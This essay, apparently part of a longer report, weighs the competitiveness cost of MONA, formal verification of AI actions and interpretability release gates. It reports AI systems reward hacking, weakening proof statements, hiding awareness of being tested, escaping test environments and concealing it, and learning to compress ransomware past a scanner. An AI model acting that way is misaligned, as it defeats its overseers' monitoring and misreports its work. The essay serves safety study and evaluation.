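Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, explained why in the comments on *MONA*, a blog post he wrote with Farquhar and Lindner. He expected the method to lower observed reward in many cases, and thought developers probably wouldn't want to use it because there was little serious reward hacking at the time, and even less that took several steps.

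Enough undetected hacking would change that answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that MONA makes an agent 10% less useful and that a hacked task is worth nothing. MONA then breaks even if the ordinary agent hacks 10% of its tasks without anyone noticing. If each hacked task also does damage equal to the value of four good tasks, MONA breaks even at 2%. These percentages include only hacks that take several steps and escape detection, because MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks and developers can correct the hacks they notice. The calculation assumes that MONA would prevent all the hacks it counts.

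Evidence since then has weakened Shah's premise. In June 2025, five months after the blog post, METR published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites. Agents also work on much longer tasks than they did in early 2025, which gives them more opportunities for multi-step hacks. But published cases are ones that somebody noticed, and for those the MONA paper recommends better monitoring and corrected rewards. Nobody has established how often current agents use multi-step hacks that go unnoticed, so the case for accepting the loss in competitiveness now is stronger than it was in January 2025 but still unproven.

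Better monitoring can also make matters worse if developers use the monitor in training. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers how to send ransomware by email. A scanner would probably catch the first attempts. If training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would gain nothing from compression unless the overseer thought compressed code was more useful. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might need MONA early for harms where even a few undetected cases would be unacceptable.

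### Can an overseer's foresight replace learning from results?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects advanced AI to learn much as human brains do, puts the alignment tax of this approach at "potentially infinite" for very capable AI, meaning that the AI might be unable to do anything significant. He agrees that the approach removes the incentive it is meant to remove. His essay, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, first appeared in 2023 as a criticism of a proposal that Karnofsky had described. Byrnes and Shah both regard that proposal as the same idea as MONA.

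One reason is that the overseer knows less about the project than the agent does. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Because the agent is trained only on approval, and not on how the aeroplane turns out, the overseer would have to prefer this question to perhaps a million others that look just as sensible. Byrnes thinks making that judgment could take almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

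Overseers also have trouble judging actions meant to gather information. Byrnes imagines an agent that asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of a rule. The overseer can't see whether the agent is really unsure, so training will favour requests that seem likely to resolve an agent's doubts, whether or not they would resolve this agent's. Byrnes also gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example of a good action that no overseer would have approved.

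Byrnes warns that these arguments may not apply to language models, and that the tax on the systems of the time might have been zero or negative. The difference between brain-like agents and language models matters most in the aeroplane example. A brain-like agent would store what it had learned about the design in its own connections, where an overseer couldn't read it. A language model agent keeps much of its knowledge of a project in a written record, which a second model could read in full before judging the next step. That would take a lot of computation, but much less than redoing the work.

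The loss in competitiveness could also be small where developers have no results to train on. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. A developer can't train an agent that advises on pension reform using results that take thirty years to arrive, so it gives up little by relying on an overseer's judgement.

Kokotajlo raised a related problem in the discussion under the Farquhar and colleagues post. He worried that under MONA, an agent that can use a computer for any purpose would learn actions that look good to its judges but don't get the job done. Shah replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but it can see what has happened so far, so it should next approve going back and then clicking on "Book". The agent would be somewhat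 inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, to prevent such simple mistakes.

The competitiveness of such an agent depends on how it compares with one trained on outcomes, and Shah took no position on that. The restaurant example also suits MONA, because the overseer can book a table without help. In Byrnes's examples, the agent understands the situation better than the overseer does, and a mistaken approval might never be discovered.

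An overseer could improve its foresight by looking at results, but this would restore the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan experiment in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the result served as approval for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Forecasts by outside experts carry a similar risk. If traders in a prediction market noticed the signal, they would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

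The authors expect that the best choice will often be an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on from there. This lets the agent use some plans that the overseer couldn't have produced, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out.

### How much the agent may do in one step

The size of a step affects both how much computation oversight takes and how much protection it gives. In Kokotajlo's sketch, an agent takes a trillion basic actions during training, each about ten tokens long, and three models use 10,000 tokens to debate each one. The debaters would write a thousand times as much text as the agent. Shah suggested letting the agent take perhaps 100 actions in each step. If each debate stayed the same length, the debaters would write only ten times as much as the agent. Shah also thought that weaker agents wouldn't need a debate,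 only an ordinary human overseer or a language model.

Larger steps leave more room for hacks within a step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA couldn't prevent this because the whole hack happened within the second step, but a penalty for long programs removed the incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

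A developer can also keep the steps small and give each action credit for the next M rewards:

credit for action i = r_i + γ r_(i+1) + … + γ^M r_(i+M) + approval of the position reached

With M = 0 this is essentially MONA, and when M covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the camera experiment, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. A longer horizon can also reduce performance. In a small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because it chooses a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly on the third. A developer would therefore have to test each setting on the task itself, since a slightly longer horizon may not recover any of the lost performance.

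## What would it cost to require proof that an AI's actions are safe?

An overseer who approves an agent's actions one at a time can misjudge any of them. Guaranteed safe AI would replace the overseer's opinion with a mathematical argument that a computer can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined this family of designs and argued that it could stay competitive with AI that has no guarantee. The paper called for more than testing because tests can find failures but can't establish that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

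The design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the outside world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Each part has its own cost, and so far only the cost of proofs has clearly fallen.

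### One action on a power grid

Suppose an AI system schedules the generators on a regional power grid. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It proposes to switch off a 200-megawatt gas plant for the next hour, which would save £20,000.

According to the world model, wind farms will supply at least 250 megawatts during that hour, the other plants can supply 900, and demand will not exceed 1,000. At most one plant will fail, which would remove up to 200 megawatts. The specification requires supply to cover demand throughout the hour. The verifier therefore calculates the lowest supply that the world model allows:

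900 + 250 − 200 = 950

This is less than 1,000, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the combination of events that would cause a shortage. The AI proposes running the gas plant at 50 megawatts, which raises the lowest possible supply to 1,000, and the plan passes. The calculation is the certificate. It covers every combination of wind, demand and failure within the model's ranges, and an engineer can check it without trusting the AI.

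Running the plant at 50 megawatts costs £5,000. All of that is performance tax for the hour, because a baseline AI would have switched the plant off. The tax depends on how precise the world model is. If forecasters could guarantee only 190 megawatts of wind, the plant would have to run at 110 megawatts and the tax would be £11,000. An operator can therefore reduce the performance tax by spending more on the model, though that spending adds to the development tax.

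Dalrymple and colleagues allow three levels of assurance. The strongest is a proof like this one, which holds in every case the world model permits. The next is an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Suppose each of the three forecasts (wind, demand and no more than one failure) has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3 in 10,000, whether or not the errors are independent. That limit would still permit a shortage every four or five months on average, so a regulator might demand better forecasts or more spare capacity.

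The weakest level is an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as computing increases. It is meant especially for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour they want. For example, the system could simulate the next hour 100,000 times and count the shortages. More simulations would bring the estimate closer to the model's true figure, but it could still be too low when the operator has to decide.

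### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, proofs were so expensive that few projects attempted them. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes seL4 as having about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that their proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2, so the proof added roughly 900% to the development effort. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take six, which would still add about 270%. At the original rate, proving a million lines of code would take some 2,300 person-years.

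Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so a model that produces nonsense can try again. He therefore expected AI to change the economics of verification completely.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The world model was a mathematical description of the Linux operating system's behaviour and of a RISC-V processor, a type of chip with a relatively simple design. The specifications came from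 fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs.

Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, each a place where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of these inputs, since 100-byte inputs alone number more than 10^240.

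The guarantee applies only to programs that run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) with a fixed amount of memory. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multiple threads, by code loaded while the program runs or by misbehaving hardware. The proofs also don't establish that a library gives the right output, so an image library that displayed every picture upside down would meet the specification as long as it never crashed. Claude also had to repair bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

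The two projects can't be compared as a simple ratio because the seL4 team proved a much stronger property, and "a few weeks" is calendar time, which leaves out staff numbers and computing costs. But some of the new proofs are closer to seL4's in strength. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard for its data format.

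In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used agents to prove security properties of the unmodified code that implements the Signal messaging protocol, including that someone who steals a current key can't use it to read earlier messages. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved a C compiler already proved correct into the proof language Lean in six weeks. People had already written the compiler's specification and original proofs, which gave the agents a head start. Even allowing for the differences between these projects, the labour needed for each proof has fallen a long way since seL4.

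### Why the other two parts have not become as cheap

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to check that the premises describe the world and that the conclusion is what they wanted. In the Signal project, agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the checker can't verify. If an expert can review 200 lines an hour (an invented figure), reviewing those 26,000 lines would take 130 hours. Reviewing the proofs would take 32,500 hours, but the checker has already verified them. DeepMind's prover agents worked without human guidance, while a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

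Writing a specification can take little work when engineers design the system themselves. Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months on seL4's top-level specification, compared with 240 on the proof. If AI reduced the work on the proof by 99%, to 2.4 person-months, the specification would take longer than the proof. By Amdahl's law, the total would still be about four person-months even if the proof took no work at all.

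AI can help to write specifications too, but its mistakes there are harder to catch. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collected several examples. In one, researchers asked Claude to model how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement, and it essentially reproduced the specification from the paper that introduced the general method. The result passed every automatic check but reflected little of the database's own code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

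In another example, a model translated a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, if two parts of the world model for the power grid contradicted each other, the verifier could approve any action.

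Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% of the translations were faithful to the original. Even a much better translator would still need supervision. If each statement had a 99% chance of being faithful and the errors were independent, a specification of 100 statements would have a 37% chance of containing no mistakes.

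Proofs that take less work to produce can even make specifications harder to protect. If developers reward an agent for finishing proofs, it can score higher by weakening the statement it has to prove, which is a form of reward hacking. DeepMind's system guards against this by accepting a proof only if it matches the approved specification, but people still have to write a good specification.

World models also take work to build, even for computer chips, whose makers publish detailed manuals. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, the security researcher Leip (2026) considers x86 chips notably harder to model than RISC-V chips, though x86 chips are much more widely used. Anthropic's proofs therefore apply to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V. Someone who wanted the same guarantee on an x86 server would need another processor model and new proofs.

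Engineers can easily test a model of software by running it alongside the original. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. The researchers then compared its results with those of standard Python on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and known oddities explained all of the roughly 850 differences. A model of a city's power grid is harder to test because an operator can't cause blackouts over and over to check its predictions. Engineers would need records of rare equipment failures, which take years to build up however fast an AI can write proofs.

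Errors may also occur below the level that the model describes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a version of zlib that had been proven correct in Lean. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program depended on. The proof did not cover the runtime, so it remained valid even though the program was unsafe to run. A more complete model would have covered the runtime but cost more.

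### ARIA's programme and its change of plan

The largest public attempt to extend this approach beyond software is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI, and is due to end in late 2027.

The first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Showing this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output through only if it passes verification. In May 2026, the programme's current director, Ammann, set out a second version in *Safeguarded AI*, with two changes.

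ARIA moved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling, specification and proof. Ammann says this was because AI had progressed faster than the agency expected. If ordinary models can already write the proofs, a developer of guaranteed safe AI no longer has to pay for a specialised one, which removes part of the development tax. But ARIA evidently still saw plenty of work to do on the tools.

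The agency also judged that international agreement on a gatekeeper was now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by using AI to produce secure software and better-protected infrastructure. This could reduce the damage from a dangerous AI even if its developer had accepted no restrictions. But the change makes the programme a weaker test of competitiveness, because ARIA no longer plans to base its case on powerful AI systems that must pass every output through a gatekeeper.

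The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann also names balancing supply and demand on energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. He looks for uses that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Two of the techniques in the thesis are directly relevant to what a guarantee would cost in these applications.

One is a certificate for a system that runs continuously, where a proof about the next hour isn't enough. Suppose x is the difference between a grid's frequency and its normal 50 hertz, and the controller at least halves x every second. Then the quantity

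V(x) = x²

falls to a quarter of its value or less each second. A difference that starts within the safe range can therefore never grow beyond it, and the verifier has to check only this one property instead of every possible future. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function. It is hard to find for a complicated system, but AI can do the searching and a small trusted program can check the result.

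The other technique combines a main controller with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. Engineers certify the combination, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. When the monitor detects the system approaching a limit, the backup takes over. The performance tax depends on how often this happens. In an invented example, if the backup costs £2,000 an hour more to run than the main controller and is needed in 3% of hours, the average loss is only £60 an hour.

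The thesis doesn't report a completed application from the programme. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. Ammann's best evidence that verified components can hold up in real use comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme. In that programme, components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

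### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Most doubts about guaranteed safe AI concern the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson, who wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, objected between them that the physical world is hard to model, that harm is hard to specify, and that few working examples exist.

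Modelling is most obviously difficult in biology. Proving that an AI's order for a piece of DNA is harmless would require a model that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence could do in a human body, and no such model exists. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution, and that a verifier can use several rival models when experts disagree. For DNA orders, the system could treat every sequence as dangerous unless it appeared on an approved list.

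This reply is sound, but it makes the system less useful. The list would block harmless new sequences along with dangerous ones, so a laboratory looking for new medicines might find the system useless. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the power grid example, where a vaguer wind forecast more than doubled the hourly loss. A cautious model is cheaper to build, but it leads to more rejected actions.

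Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't need an exact model of wind, traffic and steel to achieve this, because they could calculate safe margins. The comparison supports the claim that approximate models can give useful guarantees. It is less encouraging about capable AI, because an AI searching for high-scoring plans looks for weaknesses in the calculations, which a bridge doesn't do.

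The objection about harm is stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They propose defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once. On a power grid, "no one loses supply" is a reasonable substitute for part of what people mean by avoiding harm. For a system that gives medical or legal advice, any short list of forbidden outcomes would leave something out, and each added rule would also block some good advice.

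Bengio co-authored the 2024 paper but objects that harm can't be put into a formula. His Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability of a harm described in ordinary language. The paper includes Bengio's earlier work among its central examples, because its definition allows limits on probability as well as proofs. The disagreement is therefore about which level of assurance is practical. Replacing the formula with a trained predictor makes the specification easier to write, but the predictor may misjudge the harm, and the verifier would not detect the error.

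The lack of working examples was a stronger objection in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic and DeepMind have since proved properties of widely used software, and the falling cost of proofs makes further examples likely. But these proofs concern finished programs that run on a chip with known rules. None required an AI to prove that its next action in the physical world was safe, so there is still little practical experience that answers Dickson's objection about modelling.

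### The cost for one job and for a general assistant

The world model, as defined in the 2024 paper, should cover all future effects that matter to the specification. How much work this takes depends on what the AI can do and whom it can affect.

| Task | What the world model has to describe | What the specification has to define | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a software library | A processor, memory and Linux | Finishing without a crash | Proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks |
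| Secure messaging | A processor and what an attacker can do | Secrecy and authentication | About 26,000 lines taken on trust, with AI writing the proofs |
| Balancing a power grid | Weather, demand and equipment failures | Acceptable risk of a shortage | An intended use of ARIA's tools, with no published total |
| General assistant | Everyone its answers could affect | Harm of any kind | None |

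For a job like balancing a grid, the development tax would be substantial but finite. Grid operators already forecast demand and plan for equipment failures, so engineers would start with much of the world model. They could also turn existing safety rules into specifications. Whenever the grid gained a wind farm or power line, they would have to update the model and rerun the proofs. An operator could spread the cost over many years of use, and a supplier could sell the same tools to other operators. Where one blackout costs more than the whole system, a performance tax of a few per cent could easily be acceptable.

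A general assistant takes requests on any subject, including medicine, marriage and code. If it were asked to draft a letter to a landlord, proving that the letter would cause no harm would require a model of how the landlord might react, what the law allows and what the tenant would do next. An assistant that could answer only when it had a proof would refuse most of the questions people now ask. The performance tax would probably be prohibitive at any foreseeable development budget.

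A developer could still require proofs for some of the assistant's actions. With only a record of the assistant's payments, a verifier could check every purchase against a spending limit of £100 a day at almost no cost. The developer could also require proofs that the assistant's code is correct. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to code written by hand. These guarantees would add little to the cost of an assistant, but they would leave most of its behaviour uncovered, since an assistant that never overspent and wrote flawless code could still give a user dangerous advice.

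## How much time and computing would interpretability checks add before release?

A developer that can't prove its model safe could instead study what the model computes internally, and release it only if nothing dangerous turns up. This check would take little computing compared with training a leading model. The delay could hurt competitiveness much more, because it depends on how often models fail the check and how long repairs take, and developers have not agreed on what should count as a pass.

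A release gate of this kind needs a question about the model, a method of inspection, a pass mark and a consequence for failing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises when it is being tested. Researchers could find the internal signal that accompanies this recognition, suppress it and rerun the tests. The pass mark might be a rise of no more than one percentage point in the rate of harmful actions. A model that took harmful actions in 2% of tests normally and 7% with the signal suppressed would fail, and the developer would have to retrain it and repeat the inspection before release.

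Without a fixed pass mark and a set consequence for failing, the same experiment only informs the release decision. Managers might weigh the 7% against a rival's launch date and release the model with a warning. The experiment can still lead to repairs, and it adds little delay because it can run alongside other tests. Most checks that developers run now are of this kind.

### What it takes to read a model

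A developer can record every number its model computes, so the hard part is working out what the numbers mean. The cheapest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one thing researchers already know how to describe. They collect activations from cases with and without deception, for example, and train the probe to tell the two apart. A simple probe computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

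Here x₁ to x_d are the activations at one point in the model, and training determines w₁ to w_d and b. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and the probe reads 10,000 activations, the probe adds about one ten-millionth to the arithmetic. Finding good examples takes the most work, especially for behaviour that is rare and hard to recognise, such as deception.

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from the list. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the first step as

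c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where x is the set of activations, training sets M and b, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of c, which researchers call features, often correspond to ideas people recognise, such as hedging or a particular city.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports its computing and storage use in unusual detail. The project trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones (2 and 9 billion weights) and some layers of the largest (27 billion). It used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, or more than 700 petaflop/s-days, which is about eleven times what OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It also saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. At a hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $450,000 a month.

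A gate might need only a small part of this. Each autoencoder took less than two petaflop/s-days on average. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's audits, describes an autoencoder on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A larger model needs a larger autoencoder, but collecting the activations still takes little computing compared with training the model. *Gemma Scope* used at most 16 billion tokens of text per autoencoder. Running a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens over that much text would add about 0.05% to its training computing, since reading a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it.

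Interpreting the features takes more work. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million, though many probably overlap. One person spending a minute on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. Researchers therefore have AI models describe the features, which replaces most of the labour with computing, but people still have to check whether the descriptions are right.

Circuit tracing follows how features affect each other as a model produces an answer. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers had by then traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions, so researchers' time was the main limit.

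A newer method describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under inspection, one to describe an activation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but the developer has to train two more models as large as the first. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

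### What developers checked before recent releases

Anthropic used this last method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings with other methods, a sensible precaution that takes more researcher time.

*White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic looked for features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" in Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, adds that the company searched the activations for unspoken awareness of being tested and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. This is close to the experiment in the example above. *Overview*, another third-party summary of the same system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), describes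 a separate behavioural audit that used about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions. Earlier versions of the model had broken out of their test environments and covered up what they did, and the final version did so far less.

These inspections helped Anthropic diagnose problems, but it still released the models, and there is no sign that their findings alone could have stopped a release. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavioural tests, so the company evidently does not require each model to behave at least as well as the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The other three concern earlier models and the training process. A poor assessment would weaken the overall argument, but the company would still have to decide by how much.

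The system cards give more detail about what the company found than about how long the work took, but their dates show how quickly a required pre-release check would have to be finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. A team that needed a month per model would still have been inspecting the first when Opus 5.5 arrived, though two teams could inspect two models at once.

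OpenAI has something closer to a gate, a check that can halt work, although it applies to training and internal testing rather than release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's activations at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

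The whole system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Simple probes use so little compute that most of this probably goes to the investigators. If the monitored work made up half of a company's computing, the company's total computing would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the system. OpenAI therefore pays for it itself, and the monitoring gives customers no price reason to switch to a rival.

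### The price of a few weeks

To turn a delay into lost ground, one needs a rate of progress. By the estimate Faisal reported in November, the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If a model waits while its rivals keep improving at that rate, their tasks become longer by a factor of

2^(delay / 3.6 months)

For example, after a four-week delay, a model that could finish 40-hour tasks would face rivals that could finish 48-hour tasks. The delay can also be measured in price. Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push* gives an earlier OpenAI estimate that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fortyfold a year.

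| Delay | A delay of this length | Rivals' tasks become longer by | Rivals' cost for the same ability falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's pause announced in August 2026 | 9% | 13% |
| 4 weeks | An invented inspection | 19% | 25% |
| 3 months | Leike's figure for repeating InstructGPT's alignment work | 78% | 60% |
| 9 months | Leike's figure for doing that work the first time | 466% | 94% |

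Progress comes in jumps, when companies release models, but these figures are calculated as if it were smooth. A four-week delay could make almost no difference if no rival launched in that time, or it could let a rival launch first and win the customers. A company trying to stay in front would now lose its lead if it spent nine months, as OpenAI once did on InstructGPT.

OpenAI's two pauses are a useful comparison because they are delays that a leading developer accepted for safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next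 Web reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says it covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI said that this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, so a four-week inspection would not be much longer than the total delay one leading company has accepted. But OpenAI paused in response to particular incidents, whereas a gate would delay every release, including those of models that had shown no sign of trouble.

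On the other hand, a release gate stops less of the company's work than OpenAI's pauses, which interrupted training itself. While a finished model waits, researchers can keep training the next one, so the company loses sales but keeps most of its technical progress. This advantage shrinks if the gate also covers internal use, because staff rely on new models to write code and run experiments. There are good safety reasons to cover internal use, since a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release.

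A delay can also be partial. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Developers could stagger releases in the same way during interpretability checks, giving the model to a few closely watched customers while the inspection continued. This would recover some of the lost income, but it would mean releasing a model that had not yet passed.

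### False alarms and a gate that no model can pass

The inspection itself is only part of the wait. Suppose each inspection takes t weeks, the model fails with probability p, and each failure leads to r weeks of repairs followed by another inspection. If the chance of failing stays the same each time,

expected delay = (t + p × r) / (1 − p)

If an inspection takes two weeks and repairs take six (both figures are invented), the average delay is about 3 weeks when models fail 10% of inspections, 10 weeks when they fail half and 74 weeks when they fail 90%. The delay grows without limit as the failure rate approaches 100%, so at very high failure rates the requirement would effectively ban release.

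False alarms raise p even when the model is harmless. If researchers check 1,000 worrying features and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. The average delay for a harmless model would be about 16 weeks if nobody could tell that the alarms were false. Researchers could reduce the 63% to 1% by making each check a hundred times less likely to raise a false alarm, but the checks would miss more real problems.

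*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of error. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

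This makes it hard to choose a pass mark. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores for autoencoders can be much the same for trained and untrained networks. A high score therefore doesn't show that researchers have understood the model. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. One such test would be to run the same inspection on an untrained network, which would roughly double the computing for that part of the check.

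Developers already accept false alarms when each one affects a single answer. Anthropic set a wide safety margin for the classifiers that guard Fable 5.1 against misuse for hacking, knowing they would block some harmless requests while it worked to improve them. A customer whose request is blocked can usually rephrase it or use another model. A false alarm in a pre-release check withholds the whole model from all customers, so the company has a much stronger reason to lower the standard.

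Fixing the problems an inspection finds can also make the inspection less reliable. If a developer retrains a model until a probe stops finding deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe misses. The ransomware scanner that Farquhar and colleagues imagined would fail for the same reason. A developer could keep some methods out of training and use them only for the final inspection, but it would still learn something about how to pass from every failed attempt.

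### Can an inspection give assurance?

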